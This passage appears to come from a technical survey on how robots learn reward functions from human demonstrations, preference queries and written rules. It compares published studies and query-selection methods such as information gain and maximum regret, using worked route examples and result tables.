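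The researchers state this as a theorem, but their proof is fully convincing only for a single question. For a series, the second part is sure to be at least as large only if the robot chooses the best possible series. The robot instead picks the best next question each time, and the researchers acknowledge in the same paper that this procedure has no performance guarantee under their information measure. The practical result is probably still right. They simulated 100 users answering 15 questions in each of four tasks, with one demonstration either before or after the questions. Alignment was consistently higher with the demonstration first, but the differences were small. Having a demonstration at all mattered much more, especially after only a few questions.

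The gap in the proof matters less than the assumption that the user would give the same demonstration at the end of the session as at the start. A person who has watched 15 pairs of trajectories may have a clearer idea of what they want, and by then the robot could ask them to demonstrate something specific.

The other is that the robot knows how good the demonstrator is. In the experiment on order, the demonstration was the best trajectory in a very large set, so it contained no mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people of varying reliability in small grid worlds and found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people made few mistakes but less informative when they made many, even with the same β for both. They conclude that starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons is not good enough as a general rule.

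The three-route example shows the same reversal. The robot begins with 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The table shows how many bits one demonstration, or the best available question about a pair, is expected to remove.

| User | One demonstration | Best question about a pair |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| β = 2 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Error-free | 1.58 | 0.92 |

An error-free demonstration identifies w, since each route is best for only one of the three values. But a user with β = 1 often drives the second-best route, and route C is second-best for both w = 0.5 and w = 3, so the robot learns little from seeing them drive C. The question about A and B avoids this problem because it doesn't offer C.

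Real users are also likely to have a lower β when operating a robot than when watching one, which would further favour choices over demonstrations. Ghosal and colleagues recommend estimating β separately for each kind of feedback, and guessing low if in doubt. Overestimating β can do a lot of damage, because the probability the robot assigns to a bad demonstration under the true weights shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows.

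### Compared with demonstrations alone

Palan and colleagues first reported a study in which 15 people trained a real robot arm with both DemPref and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which uses only demonstrations. The arm had to get close to a goal, avoid a block and stay low over the table. For inverse reinforcement learning, each person gave five demonstrations through a keyboard. For DemPref, they gave one and answered 15 questions. The researchers chose these numbers because the two combinations gave similar accuracy with a simulated user. They then trained the robot in simulation on each learned reward and had it perform the task in surroundings different from those used in training. Participants watched three runs per system without knowing the weights behind them.

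Participants judged that the DemPref robot had done the task better, and said they would rather use it again (p = 0.02 for both). The robot trained only on demonstrations often did not reach for the goal. It had learned to give too much weight to avoiding the block, which did no harm in the training set-up. In one test set-up, however, the block was closer to the arm, and the learned reward penalized approaching the block more than it rewarded reaching the goal. Two reward functions had explained the demonstrations about equally well, and the robot had learned the wrong one.

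Participants did not find DemPref easier to use (p = 0.30), and several complained about controlling the arm. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and one participant found it hard to work out what the questions were about.

In the study, one demonstration and 15 questions worked better than five demonstrations when people drove a robot arm from a keyboard. Nobody trained a robot with questions alone, so the study can't show that the one demonstration was necessary. The evidence for that comes from the simulations. The researchers expect that better features and more varied training surroundings would have helped the demonstration-only robot.

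Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, compared more combinations of feedback at an equal number of interactions. Simulated users taught an arm to carry coffee, using six interactions that were all demonstrations, all rankings of the robot's trajectories, all corrections (pushing the arm while it moved), or an even mixture. A mixture of all three gave the lowest regret, which measures how far the arm's final trajectory fell short of the best one. Corrections alone did better than demonstrations alone, rankings alone, or those two together. Mehta and Losey attributed this to users giving their demonstrations all at once but making each correction after seeing what the robot had learned so far.

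This is limited evidence about DemPref for two reasons. The robot had no list of features and had to train neural networks from six interactions, which is much harder than estimating a few weights. The comparison also counts all interactions equally, as if guiding an arm through a whole task were no more work than ranking some trajectories.

### Finding the gaps in a demonstration

People may neglect some features when they give demonstrations, and the robot could try to find out which ones. The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* identifies them by how much each feature varies between demonstrations. A user who is paying attention to the cup will keep it upright every time, so its tilt hardly changes. If the user isn't watching the distance to the laptop, that distance will vary a lot.

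Some features normally vary more than others, so the researchers simulate demonstrators who attend to some features and ignore others, and record how much each feature varies in either case. Given real demonstrations, the robot computes how probable the observed variation would be for every subset of features that the user might have neglected, and chooses the most probable subset. Four features have 16 subsets and eight have 256, so a language model first removes features that most people would consider irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple.

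The robot then names the neglected feature and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account. Merker and colleagues tested this request with 12 people, who guided a real arm by hand as it carried a mug. For each of two tasks, participants gave three extra demonstrations under each of three conditions: the robot named the neglected feature, showed what it had learned so far, or gave no guidance. The researchers then measured how much the true reward of the robot's preferred trajectories changed, as a fraction of the range between the worst and best test trajectories.

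Extra demonstrations raised the robot's reward by 0.021 when people had been told what was missing. Without that explanation, they made the robot slightly worse, even though the people giving them knew all the objectives. The reward fell by 0.018 when people had no guidance and by 0.016 when they had been shown the robot's current behaviour.

Much of the benefit came from how the robot used the explained demonstrations. Because it had told people which feature to attend to, it could assume a high β for that feature and a low β for the others. Without this weighting, the explained demonstrations also lowered the reward, by 0.017. When all three conditions used it, the differences between them were no longer significant. The explanation did lead people to let the other features vary more, but 12 participants were too few to show that this change alone improved the result.

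### Asking only about the gaps

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the same researchers keep the detection step but replace the extra demonstrations with choices.

If the arm happened to pass close to the laptop in most demonstrations, the ordinary combined method may start the questions with a fairly strong belief that passing close is fine. The robot then needs its first few questions to correct this belief. Merker and colleagues correct it before the first question.

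1. Sort the features into those that the demonstrations covered well, those that they covered poorly and those that are irrelevant. For irrelevance, the robot asks a language model ten times about each feature and takes the majority answer.
2. Draw a sample of weights from the belief that the demonstrations produced, and summarise it as a multidimensional bell curve (a Gaussian distribution).
3. Edit the curve. The well-covered features keep their values. The robot discards what it believed about the poorly covered ones, and pulls the weights of the irrelevant ones towards zero.
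4. Pick questions for their expected information gain. Since most of the remaining uncertainty is about the poorly covered features, pairs that differ in those features now come out on top.
5. Tell the user which feature the robot is uncertain about and ask them to focus on it. The robot then interprets each answer as a judgement about that feature alone.

In symbols, the edited belief is

belief in w ∝ exp(−½·(w − m)ᵀ·Λ·(w − m))

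where m is the list of expected weights and Λ is the precision matrix, whose entries are large where the robot is confident. For the well-covered features, m and the corresponding part of Λ come from the demonstrations. For the poorly covered ones both are zero, which makes the belief flat, so that only the user's answers can shape it. For an irrelevant feature, m is zero and the precision is the typical precision of the well-covered features times the share of the ten answers that called the feature irrelevant. The total length of the weight vector can't exceed 1.

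The researchers first tested this with simulated users in two scenes: a robot arm carrying a utensil near a stove, and one carrying coffee past a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractors. The simulated user gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features. Across all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the corrected belief led to 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions, and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the user had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

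Some of the gain came from recognising the irrelevant features, but correcting only those did less well than the full method. Without the edits, the bell curve did worse than the standard method. If the robot wrongly classified a feature as neglected by the demonstrations, it discarded good information and started out worse than with the right classification.

A real robot arm also carried a knife in a kitchen, using what the robot had learned from ten simulated answers. When the demonstrations had not accounted for the cat, the standard method's best trajectories still took the knife considerably closer to the cat than the new method's did.

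### The study with human participants

Twelve people then answered questions about the coffee scene. The study varied whether the robot started from the corrected belief and whether it explained what it was unsure about. Every participant went through all four combinations. In each, they answered ten questions about a task in which the demonstrations had neglected the laptop and ten about a task in which the demonstrations had neglected the person.

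After ten questions, the corrected belief and the explanation had each raised the reward (p < 0.001 for both). Together they raised it by more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). The reward did not differ detectably between the corrected belief alone and the explanation alone.

In the simulations, unlike in the human study, adding an explanation to the standard method eventually made it worse. A simulated user who has heard an explanation considers only the feature it names, so the answers no longer show how to trade that feature off against the others. Without an explanation, the simulated user weighs all the features correctly apart from some random noise. Real people probably find that harder, so they have more to gain from being told which feature to consider. The human study also stopped after ten questions for each task, perhaps too early for the loss to appear.

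With an explanation, participants found the questions easier to answer and had a better idea of the questions' purpose. They also reported a lower workload, averaging about 17 with an explanation and 25 without on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. However, they did not clearly prefer any of the four versions. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing all of them.

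### Answering questions or guiding the arm

Merker and colleagues also compared the effort of choosing with that of demonstrating, using the workload scores from the two explanation conditions and those of the 12 people in the earlier study who had guided the arm by hand after an explanation.

| Score (0 to 100) | Choices | Demonstrations | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
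| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

Clicking on a preferred video is much less physical work than pushing a robot arm around. The difference in overall workload was not significant, and it nearly disappears when physical demand is left out. With 12 people in each group, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference in mental effort. The groups also came from separate studies, so some of the difference may come from the participants or the procedure. The amount of teaching differed too, with ten questions per task in one study and three demonstrations in the other.

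The comparison covers only effort. Neither study measured whether ten choices or three explained demonstrations would give the same robot better weights, which someone deciding between them would most want to know.

The choice study also made the robot's task easier than it would be in practice. The experimenters told participants the four objectives, so nobody had to work out what they wanted. Participants gave no demonstrations. Everyone started with the same initial belief, produced by a simulated demonstrator who completely ignored one feature. Most importantly, the experimenters gave the robot the correct sorting of the features in every condition. The study therefore shows that correcting the belief and directing people's attention help when the robot is told what the demonstrations missed. A robot working from a real person's demonstrations would have to infer this, and people may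 neglect a feature only partly, or only some of the time.

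## The case for written rules and rewards, and for revising them through choices

A site manager who wants robots to stay out of the paint shop can draw a line around it on the map. The rule applies from the first delivery, and nobody has to demonstrate anything or answer questions beforehand. An inspector can read the rule a year later, and a program can check every planned route against it.

Reward functions written as code have similar advantages. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such code is readable and runs fast even when many simulated robots train at once. Large reward models trained on data need a lot of computation to run in simulation and are hard to correct when the robot misbehaves. The contrast is weaker for a learned weighted sum of a few features, because people can read its weights too.

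Written rules are especially suitable for safety limits, which shouldn't depend on one user's taste. For example, a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization gives limits for contact between people and the robots they work beside, and a robot shouldn't exceed them just because its operator prefers fast movement.

A weighted sum is a poor way to express such a limit, because a large enough saving elsewhere can outweigh the penalty for breaking it. If driving through the paint shop carries a penalty of 100 seconds, the planner will do it whenever that saves more than 100 seconds. A hard rule removes those routes before the planner compares the rest.

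### What hand-written rewards get wrong

People can inspect a written reward for mistakes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers in which a simulated or real car learned to drive by reinforcement learning, and examined ten of the reward functions in detail.

One test by Knox and colleagues compares a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They could calculate both scores for nine reward functions, and the car that crashed scored higher under seven of them.

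It is easy to accidentally write a reward that ranks crashing above staying parked. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 3 points for a collision. If it crashes halfway through a 10-kilometre trip, it earns 5 − 3 = 2 points, while a parked car earns none.

A larger penalty fixes this case, but it has to be much larger. At 1 point per kilometre, a car with a collision penalty of 1,000 points breaks even if it crashes once every 1,000 kilometres. Any car that crashes less often than that scores better than a parked one. Knox and colleagues worked out the break-even rate for all nine reward functions. None demanded safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the most cautious one would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for such a teenager. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world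 safety standards don't apply.)

A car that is still learning crashes a lot, so a severe penalty for crashing may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

They also found that 13 of the 19 papers rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane, instead of rewarding only good outcomes. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

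Comparing the crash with the parked car only requires judging which trajectory is better, and a user answering a query makes the same kind of judgement. People can therefore use choices to check a written reward as well as to learn one.

### Why the numbers are hard to choose

Driving is complicated, and the researchers may have cared mainly about getting a car to learn at all. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave a much simpler problem to 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning. A simulated creature lives on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it should spend as many steps as possible not hungry. Each participant chose a reward per step for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, as well as the learning algorithm and its settings.

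A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been enough. But 97% of participants rewarded or penalised other things too, and 53% submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task for at least some placements of the food and water.

One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry. Each number looks sensible by itself, but rewards add up, so the best plan is to stay at the water and keep drinking, earning 0.3 per step forever. In their remarks, most participants (83%) ranked the states one at a time like this, while only 30% commented on how the rewards would accumulate.

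The participants were mostly PhD students, and seven were undergraduates, so professionals might do better. But professionals appear to work in much the same way. In a separate survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward function.

Trial and error also leads people to tune the reward to the algorithm they are using. Of 22 participants whose final reward function was right for at least the easy placements, 15 had earlier tried and dropped one that worked much better with at least one standard algorithm. A planner that reliably finds the lowest-cost route avoids this problem, but the user can still misjudge how costs add up.

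Even with examples of what someone wants, people struggle to find the right weights by hand. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to tune eight weights for landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags. Participants could watch 15 of the pairs of landings that an expert had compared and see which landing the expert preferred in each. After each adjustment, they also saw the total reward their weights gave each landing.

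Six of the participants got one more number, the trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how well the weights agree with the expert's choices. Without ties, it is

(pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs

so weights that agree with the expert on 12 of 15 pairs score 0.6. The researchers then trained a lander on each participant's final weights. It touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts for the group that saw the coefficient and 20% for the other group (p = 0.042). With groups of six and five, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

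The coefficient made the work feel easier, but participants who saw it still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who did not. Muslimani and colleagues concluded that a program should do the fitting, and then learned reward functions directly from people's choices.

Another response is to keep the written reward but trust it less. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward as evidence of what its designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. A robot that meets a new kind of terrain then has a reason to be cautious, because the designer may not have considered that terrain when writing the reward.

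A robot can also look for situations in which the written reward fails. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) selects driving scenes for the designer to check, much as active preference learning selects queries. With a simulated designer, this led to better rewards than choosing scenes at random or choosing ones that looked difficult. One useful scene was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the written reward made the autonomous car crash.

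### Rewards written by language models

A person no longer has to write the reward code. In Eureka, a system from 2023, a language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code and proposes several reward functions. A program trains a simulated robot on each. The language model then gets statistics about the best reward function and revises it, and the process repeats.

Eureka's statistics don't show whether the robot pushed a package to its destination or threw it there. Lee and colleagues therefore added a step in which a model watches videos of the robot, scores each part of the task and describes what went wrong. They used GPT-5 for both jobs and ran five rounds of revision.

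On 12 tabletop tasks, the resulting robots scored 0.95 out of 1 for following the instructions. Both their system and Eureka clearly outperformed the hand-written rewards that came with the benchmark. On four harder tasks with a simulated humanoid, the two systems succeeded about equally often, but Eureka's humanoid threw a package that it should have pushed gently. GPT-4.1 produced the scores for following instructions, so those scores depend on one language model's evaluation of another's work.

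*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found that human judges were less satisfied with such systems. The paper compared six published methods and two of its own. Two of the authors watched videos of the trained robots and rated whether each robot had completed its task, and whether it had done so in the way they expected, which they called naturalness. For simulated humanoids, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were zero. A robot arm meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

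The benchmarks' hand-written rewards were part of the problem. Simple scripts earned high scores for walking and crawling by making the humanoid hop while facing backwards or rock in place. Benchmark scores correlated with human ratings of completion at 0.78 on simple arm tasks, but at only 0.36 on tasks that assist a patient and 0.26 on humanoid tasks. There were only two raters, and they agreed less about naturalness (0.54) than about completion (0.83). However, few people would want the arm to press that hard.

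According to the same paper, a task description usually covers what the robot should achieve but leaves out much of how it should do it. Most of the rewards generated in the paper were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the coefficients. A language model can therefore suggest plausible features quickly, but someone or something still has to set the weights.

In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 for a reward that would make a two-legged robot walk. It chose the right features (speed, upright posture and height) but combined them wrongly, by adding them with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Under that reward, a robot that stands still, upright and at the right height, earns half the maximum. The benchmark's own reward multiplies posture by a term that depends on speed, so standing still earns only a sixth.

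A better model would probably avoid that mistake, but no model can infer from the words "deliver the crate" whether a particular manager would accept a 20-second delay to keep robots away from the canteen. That requires evidence about the manager, such as the manager's choices between behaviours.

Some researchers already combine written rewards with choices between behaviours. In *CLIFT* (2026), an evaluator compared pairs of attempts by a humanoid robot and chose the one that did the task better, with cleaner grasps, smoother motion and safer contact. *CLIFT* used 100 such choices to select among rewards proposed by a vision-language model. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) discards reward functions that conflict with stored preferences before training a racing car on the rest. A vision-language model supplies those preferences, though, and a person comments only on the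 best driver from each round.

### Drawing rules on a factory map

Wilde and colleagues studied a different method, in which people write the rules and their choices set the weights. They showed 31 participants a map of a simulated factory, adapted from a real one, with loading docks, an assembly line and an area with many pedestrians. Each participant drew between 10 and 38 traffic rules, with an average of 21.

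Participants didn't have to say how important each rule was. The robot started with the maximum weight on every rule, so its first routes followed the rules wherever possible. It then asked up to 20 questions, each a choice between the participant's favourite route so far and an alternative for the same delivery.

The weights are in units of time. If a user chooses an alternative that saves 40 seconds but crosses two segments of an area to avoid, the choice implies that they would accept at most 20 seconds of delay to keep the robot off each segment.

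To choose a question, the robot sampled five deliveries and planned an alternative for each, using low weights that still fitted the user's earlier answers. It then asked about the delivery whose alternative would save the most time. (The group's later maximum-regret method chooses questions differently.) After the last question, the robot kept the weights as high as the answers allowed, so it wouldn't relax rules further than the user had agreed to.

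All but one of the participants accepted at least one alternative. Participants chose the alternative 44% of the time, and for 62% of the deliveries they saw, they at some point preferred another route to the one that followed their rules.

The researchers used two measures to compare the robot's behaviour before and after the questions. The time ratio is the average duration of its deliveries divided by their duration on a map without rules. The entropy ratio measures how much freedom the robot has in choosing where to go next, relative to a map without rules. A lower ratio means more predictable behaviour.

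| Average over 31 participants (standard deviation) | Before the questions | After the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time ratio for the deliveries | 1.81 (0.43) | 1.55 (0.22) |
| Entropy ratio | 0.881 (0.064) | 0.914 (0.046) |

The original rules made deliveries take 81% longer than without rules, and the revised weights reduced this to 55%. Both changes in the table were statistically significant (p < 0.01).

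People who had drawn more rules tended to accept more alternatives. The ten participants who had used the system before did not show this pattern, and their deliveries sped up less. They had probably learned from experience how much their rules would delay deliveries, which supports the view that the newcomers hadn't known.

### How much the faster routes prove

The study provides good evidence that people underestimate the drawbacks of their rules, but it is much less clear that the revised weights describe what the participants wanted.

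Every weight started at its maximum, so answers could only weaken the rules, and weaker rules nearly always mean faster routes. Wilde and colleagues describe one exception, in which a slower route enters an area to avoid so that it can use a road the user has drawn. A participant who clicked at random would have accepted about half the alternatives, and the robot would probably have become faster for them too. A stronger test would start some participants with weights that were too low and see whether their answers raised the weights.

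That 30 of the 31 participants accepted at least one alternative is also weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who wanted the robot to follow every rule, but picked the wrong route 5% of the time, would have a 64% chance of accepting at least one alternative in 20 questions. It is more convincing that alternatives won 44% of the choices, because occasional slips can't explain a share that large.

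Four participants gave answers that no set of weights could fit. The others may have made mistakes too, because some combination of several dozen weights can easily fit 20 answers even if a few are wrong.

Wilde and colleagues also report that the differences between users shrank, and that those with the slowest initial routes gained the most. Some of this follows from the design, since weakening everyone's rules pushes all the time ratios towards their minimum of 1. The correlation between the initial time ratio and its change was −0.88, but it had to be at least as strong as −0.86 because the standard deviation of the ratios fell from 0.43 to 0.22. Two users can also have the same time ratio while their robots break quite different rules.

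The faster robot was less predictable, with a higher entropy ratio. Wilde and colleagues accept this in exchange for shorter deliveries but acknowledge that it may not always be desirable. People who share a floor with robots might prefer a slower one that always takes the same aisle, but the participants didn't have to work near the robot they were instructing.

Participants also did not clearly feel that the questions had improved the result. After each part of the study, they rated from 1 to 10 how well they had specified the robot's behaviour, and the average stayed between 7.5 and 7.9. The system scored an average of 69 and a median of 75 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire.

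The participants were also unlike the intended users. Of the 31 participants, 24 were affiliated with the University of Waterloo's engineering faculty, and 22 had completed or were pursuing a graduate degree. A shift supervisor may have reasons for a rule that an engineering student playing that role doesn't. The researchers were planning an online version to reach people who work in industrial facilities.

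Almost half the participants wanted to edit their rules while answering the questions. Some had rejected a route because it broke both an important rule and a minor one, although they would have let the robot break the minor one. The robot could not infer this from their choices. Letting people switch between drawing rules and choosing routes would probably help, since an alternative route often shows them what a rule does.

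Wilde and colleagues intend their method for rules that a robot may break if doing so saves enough time, not for mandatory safety rules. A site that used the method would have to keep the mandatory rules out of the questions. Otherwise, the robot could learn from a few hurried answers that it may enter a prohibited area if that saves enough time.

### Adding a learned correction

Adjusting the weights of written rules can't help with something the user forgot to write down. Cao and colleagues address this with a residual reward model, which adds a learned correction to a written reward:

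total reward(s, a) = written reward(s, a) + correction(s, a, written reward)

Here s is the robot's current state and a is its action. The written reward never changes. For a task that involves moving an object, it might be the negative of the sum of two distances, from the gripper to the object and from the object to its goal. The correction comes from a neural network whose output stays between −1 and 1. People compare short clips of the robot's attempts, and training adjusts the network until the total reward fits their choices under the logistic model.

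The researchers tried starting rewards written by hand, written by GPT-5 and inferred from demonstrations. In most experiments, a program answered the queries according to the benchmark's own reward function. On two simulated tasks, robots succeeded at most 60% of the time when trained only on hand-written starting rewards, and 100% of the time when the correction was added.

A starting reward also makes the robot less sensitive to wrong answers. The table shows how often the robot succeeded at pressing a button when the program deliberately gave some wrong answers.

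| Wrong answers | Choices only | Hand-written start | GPT-5 start | Start from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.0% | 98.8% | 91.3% | 46.5% |
| 15% | 2.3% | 46.0% | 48.7% | 28.8% |

The researchers also tested policies on a real robot arm after training them in simulation. When the task was to pick up a cube and move it to a target, policies trained with a simple hand-written starting reward succeeded in 95% of attempts, while those trained without one never succeeded. For reaching or pushing the cube, the final success rates were almost the same with or without the starting reward.

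This method needs far more answers than the factory robot did because it trains a neural network. At 50 answers per 5,000 training steps, the policy for picking up the cube had used about 8,000 answers, all generated by a program. In the one test with human answers, five volunteers gave 400 in total for a window-opening task, and the robot learned the task faster than it did without a starting reward.

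Cao and colleagues even reversed the sign of the hand-written reward, so that it penalised progress. The robot still learned to press the button every time, but on a door-unlocking task it learned more slowly than with no starting reward. The learned correction can therefore make up for a mistaken reward, but it is also a safety risk because it can overturn a good one. If a penalty for pressing too hard on someone's arm were just one term added to the others, the correction could outweigh it. The limit has to be a separate constraint that the correction can't affect.

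When the volunteers compared clips, the screen also showed each clip's total under the benchmark's written reward, to help with close calls. Cao and colleagues report that when the higher-scoring clip looked clumsy or indirect, most volunteers preferred the other one. They give an example but no counts, so it is unclear how often this happened. In their other experiments, a program stood in for a person and usually or always favoured the higher total. Those experiments therefore measure how well a robot can recover the benchmark's reward, which the people who watched the robot didn't always agree with.

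## Which behaviours to show next

Researchers agree that the robot should ask the question whose answer will teach it the most, but they disagree about what it needs to learn. Sadigh, Bıyık and their co-authors mostly want it to become certain about the weights. Wilde's group wants it to find a good trajectory, even if the weights remain uncertain. In the example with three delivery routes, route B is best for every w above 2, so a question that distinguishes w = 3 from w = 30 teaches the robot about the weights without helping it choose a route.

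Both groups use greedy rules, which pick the best next question without planning later ones. Bıyık and colleagues point out that finding the best series of questions is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in general.

### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues choose the question that should remove the most "volume" from the belief. Before a question, the robot's beliefs add up to 1. If the robot updates them after an answer but skips the rescaling, the total shrinks to P, the probability it gave that answer beforehand, so the answer has removed 1 − P. For two options with predicted probabilities P1 and P2, the average over both answers is

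expected volume removed = P1·(1 − P1) + P2·(1 − P2) = 1 − P1² − P2²

Bıyık and Sadigh give a more cautious version that maximises the smaller of 1 − P1 and 1 − P2. In both versions, the best question is one whose answer the robot can't predict, as in a guessing game where each question should halve the possibilities.

But the answer to an uninformative question can also be unpredictable. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same trajectory twice is an optimal query under this rule. With two options, if P1 is ½ + x and P2 is ½ − x, the expected volume removed is ½ − 2x², which has its maximum of ½ at x = 0. If the two trajectories are identical, every user picks each with probability ½, whatever their weights, so x is 0. The query therefore gets the highest possible score, even though the robot learns nothing from the answer. With K options, the maximum is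 1 − 1/K, and K copies of one trajectory reach it.

Pairs of nearly identical behaviours score almost as well. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that is unsure how fast to reach for a plate, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Using volume removal, the robot would ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

They argue that the rule has worked in practice only because the optimiser tends to get stuck on other, more useful queries before it finds the useless one. The proof also requires the probabilities of the two answers to add up to one. The simplified formula that Bıyık and Sadigh use to speed up their sampling breaks this condition because it gives both answers a value of 1 when the trajectories are identical. A robot that scored its queries with that formula would calculate that identical trajectories remove no volume.

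### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues replace volume with information. Their rule picks the query with the largest expected drop in uncertainty about the weights, measured in bits. The information that an answer gives about the weights equals the information that the weights give about the answer, so the same quantity can be written as

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer given w)

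where H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the user will say. The second is the user's own uncertainty, the part of the answer that would remain a coin toss even if the robot knew the weights. A good question is hard for the robot to predict and easy for the user to answer.

In practice the robot computes this from M sampled sets of weights:

(1/M) × sum over answers q and samples w of P(q | w) · log2[ M·P(q | w) / (sum over samples w′ of P(q | w′)) ]

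This takes about as much computation as volume removal. The table gives the scores for the three-route example, assuming that w is equally likely to be 0.5, 1.5 or 3 and that the user's choices follow a logistic model with β = 1.

| Query | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | User's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.492 |
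| A or C | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.448 |
| B or C | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.490 |
| A or A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.500 |

Volume removal scores the useless query highest and gives "A or B" and "B or C" nearly the same score, because the answers to both are about equally hard for the robot to predict. Information gain scores "B or C" clearly lower than "A or B", because the user would often be guessing between B and C, whose costs differ by at most 1.5 minutes under each of the three candidates.

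### Equivalence regions

Both rules treat all uncertainty about the weights alike, including uncertainty that makes no difference to the route. In their 2019 work on equivalence regions, Wilde and colleagues therefore count routes. Using a fixed error rate, the robot updates its belief in each set of weights that share a best path, again without rescaling. It picks the query with the largest expected value of

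1 − (sum of the updated beliefs over all regions)

This is volume removal applied to routes. It matters because the regions of weights that belong to each route differ greatly in size, so a question can remove a huge number of weights that all belong to one route and still leave dozens of other routes possible.

With equal beliefs and p = 0.9, "A or B" scores 0.50 in the example, and the other two pairs each score 0.46. Part of that lead is spurious, because the boundary between preferring A and preferring B runs through route C's region. The robot therefore halves its belief in C whichever route the user chooses, and this reduction raises the pair's score.

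The number of regions can also grow exponentially with the number of rules on the map. Wilde and colleagues prove that counting the regions is at least as hard as counting all the paths through a graph, so they work with a sample. In their later paper on maximum regret, they add that in some problems no available question affects more than a few regions, which makes learning slow.

### Maximum regret

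That paper looks at how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the robot learns weights u and plans the best path for them, P, but the user's weights are really v. The regret is the cost of P to this user, divided by the cost of the user's own best path:

r(u, v) = c(P, v) / (lowest possible cost under v)

A regret of 1 means no loss, and 1.2 means the user's cost is 20% higher than necessary. Because regret is a ratio, an extra minute increases it less on a long trip than on a short one.

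The robot considers pairs of weights and would show the user the best path for each. It adds up the regret in both directions and multiplies the sum by its belief in each set of weights:

score = belief in u × belief in v × [r(u, v) + r(v, u)]

A high score means that either path could well be the right one and that following the wrong one would have a high cost. The robot learns from the user's choice which of the two mistakes to avoid. The formula has no term for the user's uncertainty, but Wilde and colleagues expect the questions to be easy to answer because the two paths differ a lot in cost.

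For the first question in the example, all beliefs are equal, so only the regrets matter. The sum is 14/9 + 9/6.5 = 2.94 for A and B, 9.5/8.5 + 7.5/6.5 = 2.27 for A and C, and 9/8.5 + 10/9 = 2.17 for B and C. The robot therefore asks about A and B, as it would under information gain.

### The second question

Once the user has picked B, the rules start to select different behaviours to show next. The robot now assigns the three values of w probabilities of about 0.04, 0.37 and 0.59.

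| Query | Information gain (bits) | Belief-weighted regret |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, again | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| A or C | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| B or C | 0.11 | 0.47 |

The regret criterion next selects routes B and C. Route A is best only for w = 0.5, and the robot now assigns that value a very low probability, which lowers the score of every pair that includes A.

A robot that maximises information gain now asks the user to choose between A and B again. It is mainly unsure whether w is 1.5 or 3, and a second answer could settle this. A user with w = 3 would pick A less than 1% of the time, but a user with w = 1.5 would pick it 38% of the time. If the user now picked A, the robot's belief in w = 3 would fall from 0.59 to 0.02.

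This works only if the user's errors are independent each time the question is asked. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) contrasts such errors with persistent ones, where the same question always gets the same answer. A person who chose B a moment ago will probably choose B again, because they remember the choice or have a reason the robot doesn't measure. The second answer then adds no information, but the robot would still raise its belief in w = 3 to 0.72. Forbidding exact repeats helps only a little, because a near-copy of the question has the same problem.

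The difference between the two rules also depends on the choice model. If the robot assumes a fixed error rate of 10%, information gain selects the comparison of B and C too, because it yields 0.53 bits, compared with 0.12 bits for asking about A and B again. B and C have similar costs, which makes the user's choice between them weak evidence only under the logistic model.

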